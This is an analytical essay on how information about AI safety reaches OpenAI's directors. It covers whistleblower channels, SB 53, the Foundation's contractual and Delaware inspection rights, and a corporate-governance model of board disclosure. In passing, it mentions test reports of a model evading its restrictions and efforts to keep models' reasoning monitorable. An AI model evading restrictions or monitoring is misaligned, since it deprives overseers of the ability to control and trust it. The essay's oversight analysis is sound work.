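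The board created the Mission and Strategy Committee to work on the "implementation and advancement of the core mission", but what management must report to it is not public. Under the California agreement, the committee's members must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior managers of the PBC must be available every quarter. The meetings could expose a gap in the directors' knowledge by chance, if state officials asked them about something the managers had already mentioned. Nothing is public about when the meetings take place or what they cover.

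The 2025 agreement also requires three committees at the PBC (Audit and Risk, Compensation, and Nominating and Governance), but it doesn't specify what managers have to tell them. Only independent directors can sit on the committees, and the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two of the directors, Vélez and Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. It also found no public confirmation that the committees exist or of who sits on them.

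### How OpenAI handles employees' concerns

The hotline, the Integrity Line, opened in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Staff can use it at any hour without giving their names. The board announced it, but the company's Compliance department runs it, so reports go there first and reach the directors only if someone passes them on.

That October, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy on raising concerns. Under the policy, the company would investigate alleged misconduct and send certain kinds of allegations directly to the board's Audit Committee. Complaints about business decisions, explicitly including product launches, would go to the teams responsible for the subject. If an engineer objected to a launch without alleging that a rule had been broken, the objection could therefore have gone to the people who had decided to launch.

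In January 2026 OpenAI replaced this with a 13-page policy that treats AI safety concerns as a separate category (OpenAI, 2026). Its examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in the launch process. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and tries to determine whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. It may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise it may escalate the concern to senior leaders, the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that assesses risks under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

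The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who report problems at AI companies, had criticized the earlier version of the policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Employees who report misconduct should now get an acknowledgment within two business days and usually an update within 30 days. But AIWI found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, and no way for employees who disagree with the outcome to take their concern to the SSC themselves.

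The new policy improves on the old one by naming the SSC as a possible recipient, but it is vaguer about the Audit Committee. In 2024 OpenAI said it followed a process for referring certain categories of misconduct to that committee. Now it says only that it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The policy also describes the SSC as a committee of "the Company's Board of Directors", but there have been two boards since the recapitalization, and the SSC belongs to the Foundation's. This may be loose drafting, but an employee deciding whom to trust would want to know which board will hear the complaint.

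OpenAI had given a more reassuring account two months earlier to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In answers reproduced in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said that employees could report to a director or a board committee, that the Audit Committee shared responsibility for the system, and that investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. But neither version of the policy lists a director among the people an employee can approach. Both lists are only examples, so OpenAI's answer may be accurate, but an employee who relied on the policy would not learn about this option.

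Former employees can often speak more freely than current ones because they no longer have a job to lose. But The Information reports that OpenAI used to make departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, and that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from them, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. It told the Future of Life Institute that only these mutual agreements remained, and that its confidentiality clauses did not restrict reports to regulators or within the company. Directors can now hear more from former staff if they contact them or follow their public statements. But OpenAI did not include former employees among those its policy protects from retaliation.

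### What California law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) is the only one of these rules that legally requires employees' reports to reach directors. A large AI developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously and must give those who do monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

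The duty covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost their protection while the bill was going through the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The duty applies only to reports in which the employee believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken California's transparency rules for AI developers. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

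A skipped safety review would not usually show a danger on that scale, but it could still break the transparency rules, which require a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. OpenAI has two frameworks, though, and it wrote the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws such as SB 53. Not For Private Gain found that the newer framework lacks the Preparedness Framework's requirement that the SAG decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and that it mostly applies to models released outside the company. If only the Preparedness Framework required the skipped review, OpenAI could argue that skipping it broke no law and that the report did not have to go to the directors.

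SB 53 probably does not entitle Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, to the quarterly reports. The reports go to officers and directors of the "large frontier developer", the company that trained the model, which is presumably the PBC or one of its subsidiaries. The Foundation is an "affiliate" under the law because it controls the PBC, but the definition mentions affiliates only to count their revenue toward the $500 million that makes a developer large. A court might read the law more broadly, since the legislature asked for a liberal interpretation, but the legislature could easily have included affiliates' directors and did not.

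This gap may matter little in practice. Nine Foundation directors should receive the reports as directors of the PBC, unless a subsidiary counts as the developer, and Kolter and Christiano get the PBC board's papers as observers. They would miss the reports only if managers circulated them separately from those papers. That would be unfortunate, because these two are the directors best able to judge a technical complaint. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he hoped to help the SSC with expertise, and that expertise would be useful in judging a complaint about a missing review.

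If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, SB 53 exempts the company from having to share the report with that person. But the law does not forbid sharing it, and other officers who work for the accused may still receive it. AIWI could not find a commitment to quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though the company may be sending them anyway. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million covers breaches such as failing to follow the published framework, but not failure to send these reports to directors.

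### Where the engineer's report would stop

The table sorts the channels by who controls them, starting with those that management controls most.

| Channel | Who controls it | Where the report could stop | What would carry it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's manager or the SAG | Management | Someone accepts the chief executive's answer | A rule that the SSC hears of every exemption from review |
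| Integrity Line, as a safety concern | Management | Compliance treats it as a decision already made | Automatic escalation when the concern is about the chief executive |
| Integrity Line, as misconduct | Management | Compliance does not notify the Audit Committee | Compulsory notice when the accused is an executive |
| Quarterly reports under SB 53 | Management, under a legal duty | The complaint falls outside the law, or arrives after the release | Immediate notice of complaints about a planned release |
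| Board committees and private meetings with staff | Directors | No director asks about the model | Regular meetings with safety staff |
| A message to a director | The engineer | The engineer is afraid, or the director does nothing | A published address and clear protection |
| The California Attorney General | The engineer, then the state | The office does not tell the directors | A state inquiry that reaches the board |

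The engineer would probably start with a manager, as OpenAI's policy encourages. The manager asks around and hears that the chief executive said no review was necessary. Many complaints should end there, because directors cannot settle every technical disagreement. But here the reassurance comes from the person whose decision the engineer is questioning.

If the engineer then uses the Integrity Line, the response depends largely on how Compliance classifies the report. OpenAI's policy treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. A misconduct report can lead to a formal investigation and perhaps a notice to the Audit Committee, while a safety concern gets only the informal review. The chief executive's statement makes the informal review more likely, because if he sincerely believed the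 model was exempt, any violation was unintentional.

Compliance could still ask the lawyers and the SAG whether they had exempted the model, as Murati checked with Kwon in 2023. If their answers did not match the chief executive's, he had made the decision without sufficient information, and the SSC would be the obvious place to send the complaint. But the policy lets Compliance decide whether to send it there, and Compliance's staff work for a company he runs. AIWI says it is unclear how independent Compliance is from executives.

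The policy has a similar weakness at the end of a misconduct investigation. Investigators report their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The chief executive's only manager is the board, so a sensible investigator would report to the board, but the policy does not require it. OpenAI could fix both problems by adding one sentence that requires any credible complaint about the chief executive to go to the chairs of the SSC and the Audit Committee within a few days.

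The SSC might notice the missing review without the engineer's help. Kolter's testimony referred to a "final review" of models, so the committee evidently expects to see something before at least some releases. It would be unlikely to miss the lack of a safety review for a major new model. A missing review is more likely to go unnoticed for a smaller release, because anyone who thinks a model like GPT-4 Turbo needs no safety review may well think the committee doesn't need to see it either.

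OpenAI has not published the board's September 2024 resolution setting out the SSC's authority, so outsiders do not know who decides which releases the committee considers. If the SAG sent the committee a list of every model that skipped a review, with the reason and the name of the person who approved the exemption, the directors could check each reason. The list would take a few minutes to read, and no employee would have to accuse anyone.

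The quarterly reports under SB 53 are a useful backstop, but they can reach the directors too late to stop a release. If a complaint arrives just after one report, the directors might not hear of it for three months, and the model could have been in use for most of that time. They could still investigate and prevent a repetition.

Writing directly to a director would be much faster, but the engineer would have to be careful how they did it. OpenAI's policy now lists "using non-approved communication channels" and mishandling restricted data as examples of misconduct. A disappearing email like the one Sutskever sent might count as both if it contained screenshots of internal messages. OpenAI has good reasons for these rules, which protect its models and preserve records for lawsuits, but they give an anxious employee another reason to stay silent.

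SB 53 does not clearly protect the engineer either. It covers disclosures to federal authorities, the California Attorney General and "a person with authority over the covered employee". A director of the PBC might qualify. Kolter and Christiano qualify less clearly, because they have authority over the company's releases, not its staff. The engineer therefore has clearer protection under this law when reporting to the state than when writing to the chair of OpenAI's safety committee. Another California law also protects whistleblowers. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, but AIWI notes that employees may not be able to enforce it in court.

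### What is known about how people have used these channels

OpenAI has not published how many people have used the Integrity Line, how many of their reports concerned AI safety or how many reached a board committee. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that the company had not committed to publishing such statistics. No hotline report is publicly known to have reached a director. This is only weak evidence that the hotline fails, because a confidential system that worked well would also rarely produce public examples. Yearly totals would be much better evidence and would not identify anyone.

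When Christiano joined the board, he wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify very little about OpenAI's reporting channels. From 2027 the California Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports that the office reviews, but the summary will combine reports from all companies and leave out those that never reach the state.

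There is more evidence about direct contact with directors. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the SSC and the SAG, among others. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Safety staff do therefore sometimes talk to directors. But Balesni believed the executives supported his work, so his position was very different from that of an engineer with a complaint about the chief executive.

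Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary he wrote with two other critics, quotes OpenAI as saying that the mishandling happened "outside established company procedures". Koch runs AIWI and clearly takes the researchers' side. Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, but none of the three researchers claims that OpenAI dismissed them for contacting a director.

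The dismissals could still discourage the engineer. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where the limits were. They have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals. Evidence of a skipped review would probably be in confidential documents, and an employee who has just seen colleagues dismissed over confidential information may not risk sending such documents to a director without knowing whether that is allowed.

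*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. A promise from Altman would be useful, but one from the directors would be more useful because the engineer's complaint is about Altman. The directors could tell staff how to reach the Safety and Security Committee, what evidence they may send, and that nobody may dismiss them for any reason after they have written to the committee unless the committee agrees.

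Outside evaluators could eventually give directors another source of information. Altman said in September that he would give independent researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot program announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators have less to fear from the chief executive than an engineer does, although they depend on the company for access. If they could see the record of completed safety reviews and send their findings directly to the SSC, they could report a missing review without an employee having to take that risk.

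## What the OpenAI Foundation has been entitled to know since October 2025

Employees and outside evaluators give directors information when they choose to. The Foundation also has information rights over the PBC, which it can use without waiting for anyone to come forward.

The nonprofit had less need of information rights before the recapitalization, because its board was the only board the managers answered to. The PBC has its own board and other stockholders, so the Foundation cannot treat the PBC's files as its own. Its access depends on the restructuring agreements, contracts between the two organizations and Delaware corporate law.

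The California Attorney General's Office (2025) made its agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph, and nearly all of California's terms on information have a counterpart in Delaware's statement. One exception is California's right to advance notice if either headquarters is leaving the state. The paragraph numbers used here are California's.

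### What the chair of the safety committee receives

Paragraph 10 gives the chair of the SSC, currently Kolter, the right to attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He must also receive all the information the PBC's board regularly gets, and anything else it gets about AI safety and security.

This is more useful than a right to ask for papers, because Kolter does not have to know that a paper exists or explain why he wants it. Sitting in on the committees could also be valuable, because directors worried about lawsuits or finances ask different questions about a risky model than safety specialists do.

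Under this wording, Kolter has no clear right to a one-off paper that managers send the PBC's board if they regard it as purely commercial. That could include a plan to give a business partner early access to a model, even if the plan raises safety questions. He would normally hear about it at the board's meeting, but Delaware boards can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing. OpenAI's nonprofit board did this in September 2024, when it set out the SSC's powers. California's wording also covers only information shared with "the PBC Board", which might not include an email to two or three directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its own terms refers to information shared with "PBC directors", which is slightly broader.

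These gaps probably do little harm now, because D'Angelo and Nakasone sit on both the SSC and the PBC's board. They receive the board's papers anyway and can raise anything that bears on safety.

A much bigger limitation is that Kolter's right covers only what reaches the PBC's board. If managers never take a matter to that board, paragraph 10 gives him no right to learn of it, and they haven't broken the agreement. The right would not have helped with any of the four main episodes the former directors complain about. An observer at their meetings would have heard nothing about three of them. On the fourth, the GPT-4 enhancements, the observer would have heard the same untrue statement from Altman that the directors heard.

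Paragraph 10 applies only to the chair. Christiano is an observer too, but under a commitment on OpenAI's website that the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board would also observe the PBC's. Outsiders do not know whether he has the same right to papers as Kolter, or whether OpenAI could take it away.

Christiano's appointment also doesn't quite fit California's wording. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit board. Read literally, this meant that someone already on that board in October 2025 should have left the PBC's board, but OpenAI brought in a newcomer. That satisfies Delaware's version, which, as its Department of Justice summarizes it, requires only that the nonprofit board have two directors who are not on the PBC's. Even *OpenAI Report Card* counts California's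 requirement as met. Christiano brings technical expertise, but a director who had stepped down from the PBC's board would have known what managers usually send it, and so might have noticed when something was missing.

### What the Foundation can demand

Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation a way to get information that managers have not taken to the PBC's board. The Support and Services Agreement, which lets the Foundation borrow the PBC's staff, also gives the Foundation access to advanced research, AI models and the PBC's employees. If the two organizations disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the nonprofit board decides. The PBC cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

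As written, this right is far broader than Kolter's. The Foundation could ask the head of a testing team to brief the SSC every month, or borrow two engineers to go through the records of failed tests. It could insist on either over managers' objections, even if nobody had ever mentioned the tests to the PBC's board.

The PBC's lawyers might still resist such a request. Paragraph 13 covers services and resources but does not mention incident reports or company records. When the Delaware Department of Justice explained its aims, it treated access to OpenAI's technology, along with the money, as part of a fair deal for the nonprofit, so the negotiators may have been thinking mainly of a charity that needs AI models for its grant programs. But in November 2025 Not For Private Gain read the paragraph as covering the information the Foundation requires. This reading seems right, because overseeing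 safety is part of the Foundation's mission and access to employees would be of little use if they could not answer questions.

The more practical difficulty is that the nonprofit board as a whole makes the final decision. Kolter and Christiano have two of its eleven votes, so if everyone voted, they would need the support of four colleagues who also sit on the PBC's board. If those colleagues agreed, the Foundation would hardly need paragraph 13, because they could use their positions as PBC directors to press its managers for the same things. Paragraph 13 would matter much more if the two boards had different members.

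The SSC's power to hold up a release is probably more useful for getting information. Paragraph 9 calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the PBC does about safety and security, and paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release. If managers need the committee's approval, the committee can withhold it until it has seen the evidence. Kolter testified that the committee's requests for more data delayed several releases, which suggests that this works.

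But the committee can use its approval right only if it knows a decision is coming. Managers might not tell it about a decision they think falls outside "safety and security", a term OpenAI has not publicly defined.

Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. For example, they could not properly keep a worrying test result from the Foundation to protect the share price. But this rule applies to the directors, and managers largely decide which test results the directors see.

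### Inspection rights under Delaware law

The Foundation and its directors also have rights that do not depend on the restructuring agreements. Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets stockholders and directors inspect a company's records, though the terms for stockholders are very different from those for directors.

A stockholder has to make a written demand under oath and have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. Delaware courts also expect a stockholder who wants to investigate to have some credible basis for suspicion. In March 2025, seven months before the recapitalization, Delaware's legislature narrowed what stockholders can get. They must now describe the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the right mostly covers formal documents, including minutes, papers that the board or a committee received in connection with its decisions,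 annual financial statements, and questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers. To get other records, such as internal emails or test logs, a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential.

The Foundation can use this right because it owns stock in the PBC. Since the 2025 change, the right has had much the same weakness as Kolter's, because it mostly covers papers that reached the board, and nine of the Foundation's directors already have those. The independence questionnaires could be an exception, since the Foundation might want to see, for instance, how Vélez and Vince described their companies' business with OpenAI.

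A director has a much stronger right to examine the company's records, for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. A company that refuses has to prove the purpose is improper. The legislature aimed the 2025 limits at stockholders, and Delaware courts have long treated a director's access as close to unlimited. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the state's Court of Chancery held that this access normally extends even to the company's legal advice, although the company can withhold advice from a director once the two are openly in conflict.

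Any of the nine directors who sit on both boards could therefore ask for every report of a model evading its restrictions during a test, including reports that managers had never mentioned to the board. Such a request would clearly be part of a PBC director's job. This right comes closest to letting the Foundation's directors find out information that nobody has volunteered, but they would still have to think to ask for the reports and find time to read them.

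Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors best able to understand a test log, probably do not have this right, because they are not directors of the PBC. They can inspect the Foundation's records, but the PBC is a separate company with other stockholders.

D'Angelo or Nakasone could ask for the log as a PBC director and share it with the rest of the SSC. *Kalisman* offers some support for this, because the court said that when a director serves as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder can generally see what the director sees. The Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors, though a court might not regard them all as the Foundation's representatives. The simplest solution would be for the PBC to give every SSC member the same access to safety records as its directors have.

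### Who can learn what

The table sets out the main rights. Several of them overlap, and having a right does not mean that anyone has used it.

| Who | What they may learn | From whom | By what right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter, as SSC chair | What the PBC's board regularly receives, its other safety papers, and what people say at its meetings | PBC managers, through the board | Paragraph 10 |
| Christiano, as an observer | Probably much the same | PBC managers, through the board | OpenAI's own commitment |
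| The SSC | Evidence it asks for before approving a decision | PBC managers | Approval contract under paragraph 9, and the power to halt releases |
| The nonprofit board | Research, and what employees can explain | The PBC | Support and Services Agreement under paragraph 13 |
| The Foundation, as a stockholder | Minutes, papers behind board decisions and independence questionnaires | The PBC | Section 220 |
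| The nine directors on both boards | Nearly any PBC record | The PBC | Section 220, as PBC directors |
| Both attorneys general | Operations, progress toward the mission and planned structural changes | PBC managers and the Foundation | Paragraphs 18 and 19 and their Delaware counterparts |
| The California Attorney General | The SSC's approval contract, and evidence in an investigation | OpenAI | Paragraph 9 and state investigative powers |
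| The public | Progress toward the mission, once a year | The PBC | Paragraph 17 |

### The effect of overlapping boards

The nine directors who sit on both boards do not have to write requests or wait for managers to decide what the Foundation may see. If the boards shared no directors, the Foundation would depend on management's summaries and on enforcing its contracts, and it might well know less.

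The disadvantage is that the Foundation has few independent reviewers. If a management report leaves out a failed test, the same nine people miss it in both roles. Kolter and Christiano may spot the omission, but they are reading the same report. If the two boards had different members, managers would have to explain themselves twice, and someone on the second board might ask a question the first had not thought of.

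The overlap also makes it harder for directors to know which organization they are acting for. Not For Private Gain said that even the most conscientious people would find it difficult to keep the two roles apart. Suppose the Foundation could use ten engineers to help the SSC, but the PBC wants them to work on its next model. The nine directors, who know both organizations' needs, might settle the matter sensibly in five minutes, or they might never raise it because they know the PBC is short of engineers. Either way, there would be no written request and refusal to examine later.

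Kolter and Christiano are also freer to ask unwelcome questions, because they have no seat on the PBC's board to lose. Not For Private Gain reports that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's stockholders can remove its directors, though stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of them in twelve months. Such a removal is unlikely, because if every share voted and the Foundation used a 26% stake to oppose it, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it.

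The annual training on directors' separate duties, under paragraph 21, is meant to deal with divided loyalties. It might prompt directors, as overseers, to ask for documents they would not have thought to request as the managers' colleagues. But the paragraph does not require the training to cover their information rights. The PBC's chief compliance officer would be an awkward person to teach those rights, because the Compliance department screens hotline reports. The outside lawyers who share the teaching could cover them instead, especially if the Foundation chose the lawyers.

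### What the attorneys general can find out

OpenAI's managers also give information to the attorneys general, who could learn things that the Foundation's directors do not know. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to help set an agenda before its regular meetings with California officials and to give them "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The officials can meet senior managers more than once a quarter if needed, but they are entitled to meet only the directors on the Mission and Strategy Committee. The paragraph does not require SSC members to attend, although they should know the most about safety.

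The paragraph also does not require managers to tell the Foundation what they have told the attorneys general. Sending the SSC a copy of everything they gave those officials would take almost no effort, and it would let the directors check that they were not being told less.

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, or a reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights. The notice must include all material facts, or it does not count as filed. The state can also ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement indirectly helps the directors, because they cannot give the state all the material facts without first getting them from the PBC. But it covers only changes to OpenAI's structure and the location of its headquarters, so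 paragraph 19 does not require notice of a model release or a security breach.

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. Delaware law would otherwise require only a statement to stockholders every two years, which need not be public. A company asked to demonstrate progress will tend to report good news, and the directors should already know most of what it publishes. The report could still inform them indirectly, because employees and outside researchers can read it and point out what is wrong. Not For Private Gain called for the first report, due in the autumn of 2026, to explain how managers had kept the SSC informed of safety incidents.

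Despite these rights, the attorneys general also depend on OpenAI's candor. California had investigated for a year and a half before it accepted the deal, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware had hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis & Company, according to *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (The Philadelphia Inquirer). Even so, California's agreement states that the Attorney General is "solely relying" on what OpenAI provided. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, which the nonprofit oversees, signed the agreement and vouched for that information on the nonprofit's behalf.

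California's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. If the state found that OpenAI had concealed something important, it could argue that the promise no longer applied. A director usually has less protection, because one who approves a model's release based on an incomplete report can complain afterward but may be unable to undo the release.

California can also compel OpenAI to provide information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the state sent the company an investigative subpoena for more details about the security and risks of its models. The state sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards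 and monitoring.

Investigators often want formal evidence even from a cooperative company, so the state's subpoena does not show that its regular meetings with OpenAI had failed. But the meetings may now become less frank, since OpenAI's lawyers will worry that the state could use anything managers say. The Foundation's directors, however, could learn things from the lawsuit that management has not told them. The state's lawyers may be able to question employees under oath and obtain internal documents, as Musk's lawyers did, and some of what they find is likely to become public.

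### Where these rights are written down

The PBC's certificate of incorporation is public, and Not For Private Gain describes provisions in it that set the company's mission, require the Foundation's approval for certain changes and govern the removal of directors. None of these provisions gives the Foundation a right to information. Apart from section 220, the Foundation's rights to information therefore come mainly from the restructuring agreements and from contracts that OpenAI has not published.

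Three unpublished documents are especially important. The Support and Services Agreement should show how the Foundation requests staff or research and whether it can ask for records. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right should show what counts as a safety and security decision. The third is the written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit board set out the committee's authority. The governance guidelines and the conflict-of-interest policy are also unpublished.

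Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to give California the SSC's approval contract and any material amendments to it. Paragraph 13 doesn't require this for the Support and Services Agreement. The Foundation and the PBC, whose boards share nine members, could therefore agree to narrow the Support and Services Agreement without telling the state. A drastic change would breach the restructuring agreements, but California might not find out.

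OpenAI may have good reasons to keep parts of these contracts private, such as any that describe how it protects its research, but it could publish the rest. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty about the SSC by releasing the few lines that define the committee's approval right.

OpenAI might sell shares to the public in 2027, according to Dina. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. A listing could answer some questions about what those rights are, because US securities rules generally require a company going public to file its material contracts, which might include the PBC's agreements with the Foundation.

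## How much outside directors can learn in any company

OpenAI's critics think part-time directors without staff cannot know enough, while its defenders reply that boards everywhere work this way. Both claims are about outside directors in general, whom economists and lawyers have studied for decades. These researchers mostly studied for-profit companies and judged boards by profits and share prices, so only some of their findings apply to a nonprofit board whose main concern is safety.

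### Why a chief executive may tell a watchful board less

Directors advise and supervise the chief executive, and they use the same information for both jobs. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) presents a mathematical model of the dilemma this creates for him. If he tells the directors what he knows, he gets better advice but makes it easier for them to overrule him.

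In the model, the owners first choose a board whose independence, I, lies between 0 and 1. More independent directors find it easier to stand up to the chief executive. The chief executive then learns which group of projects the company should be considering and decides whether to tell the board. The directors have time to investigate only one group. If they know which one matters, they can find the best project in it. Otherwise, they learn nothing useful. Finally, they try to take control of the decision. If they fail, they can only advise the chief executive, who makes the decision himself.

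The chief executive wants a project that differs by an amount g from the one that is best for the owners. He also gets a personal benefit, b, from staying in control. Because the directors disagree with him, they shade their advice to influence him, so it removes only part of his uncertainty (A) and leaves the rest (v).

An informed board takes control with probability I × (v + g²), and an uninformed one with probability I × g². By sharing his information, the chief executive therefore raises his chance of losing control by I × v. He shares it if

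A ≥ I × v × (b − v)

The left side is his gain from better advice, and the right side is the added chance of losing control multiplied by his loss if that happens. That loss is b − v, because an informed board that takes over at least removes the remaining uncertainty. If b is larger than v, he tells the board nothing when its independence exceeds the cutoff A ÷ (v × (b − v)).

The table is illustrative and uses invented numbers, with A at 0.10, v at 0.20, b at 1.20 and g² at 0.125. Only the chief executive has the information at first, and the cutoff is 0.5. The owners' loss measures how far the chosen project is likely to fall short of the best one.

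| Board's independence | His gain from advice | His cost from sharing | Does he share? | Chance the board overrules him | Owners' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes | 8% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes, just | 16% | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No | 9% | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No | 13% | 0.41 |

The half-independent board overrules the chief executive more often than the fully independent one, because it knows enough to do so. But a fully independent board that had the information would do better than any board in the table, with a loss of 0.22. With these numbers, the owners should prefer full independence if the directors could get the information without the chief executive at least 73% of the time. Adams and Ferreira concluded that more independence does not improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

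The model supports the current OpenAI board's argument that a chief executive tells more to directors he trusts. It also helps explain why the 2023 board could not simply have punished Altman for keeping quiet. Adams and Ferreira point out that directors with limited time may not know what information they need, so they cannot tell when someone has withheld it. But the chief executive in their model can disclose or withhold information but cannot misstate it, so the model fits the launch of ChatGPT better than Altman's incorrect statement about the GPT-4 enhancements.

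In Adams and Ferreira's extension of the model, a friendlier board, meaning one whose preferences are closer to the chief executive's, gives him better advice but intervenes less often and makes worse choices when it does. An ordinary company might accept weaker supervision in return for better strategy, but a board responsible for safety has less reason to, since its main job is to supervise.

Evidence suggests that friendliness weakens supervision. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for directors who counted as independent but shared a background with the chief executive, such as military service, a home region or an industry. When at least one member of an otherwise independent audit committee had such a tie, the chief executive's bonus was on average $734,000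 higher. The average bonus was $2.6 million. The findings concern pay, but directors who give a chief executive the benefit of the doubt about his bonus may well do the same about a safety report.

Expert directors could improve matters without being friendly. More useful advice makes A larger and lets the board be more independent before the chief executive stops talking to it. A manager who is unsure how to interpret a safety test has a good reason to ask Kolter or Christiano, but a weaker one if he expects them to respond by delaying a release he wants.

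Some countries, including Germany, split the jobs of advising and supervising the chief executive between a management board and a supervisory board. In the model, the chief executive always informs the board that only advises him, but he informs the supervisory board only if better decisions (v) are worth at least as much to him as control (b). OpenAI's two boards look similar, but Adams and Ferreira assume that the boards do not pass information to each other, and OpenAI's overlap so much that they work more like a single board. Kolter and Christiano are the closest to pure supervisors, and judging by the model, managers would volunteer little to them. Kolter's right to the PBC board's papers is therefore more valuable than it would be if he could rely on managers to volunteer information.

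### Evidence from companies that had to add outside directors

It is hard to measure how much outside directors help, because companies choose them. For example, a struggling company might add outside directors to reassure investors, which would make such directors look harmful. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest in a survey of the research that many studies of boards measure the combined effect of how companies select directors and what the directors then do.

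Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas largely avoided this problem in a 2010 study, which Tung also describes. Between 1999 and 2003, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules required American listed companies to have audit committees made up only of independent directors, and then boards with an independent majority. The researchers compared how performance changed between 2000 and 2005 at companies that already complied in 2000 and at those that had to change.

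They also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company, using the number of financial analysts who forecast its earnings, how much those analysts disagreed, and how wrong their forecasts were. They rated a company as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it and their forecasts were poor.

On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference to performance. But it helped companies that were easy to learn about and hurt those that were hard to learn about. The table shows the changes associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

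| Cost of learning about the company | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Annual stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.3% higher | 8.1% higher | 3.8% higher |
| Highest quarter | 1.7% lower | 15.8% lower | 2.4% lower |

OpenAI would probably belong in the highest quarter because its shares do not trade publicly and even specialists find it difficult to judge a new model. Its nonprofit board has a much larger proportion of outside directors than it had in November 2023. Taken literally, the study suggests this change would make the company perform worse.

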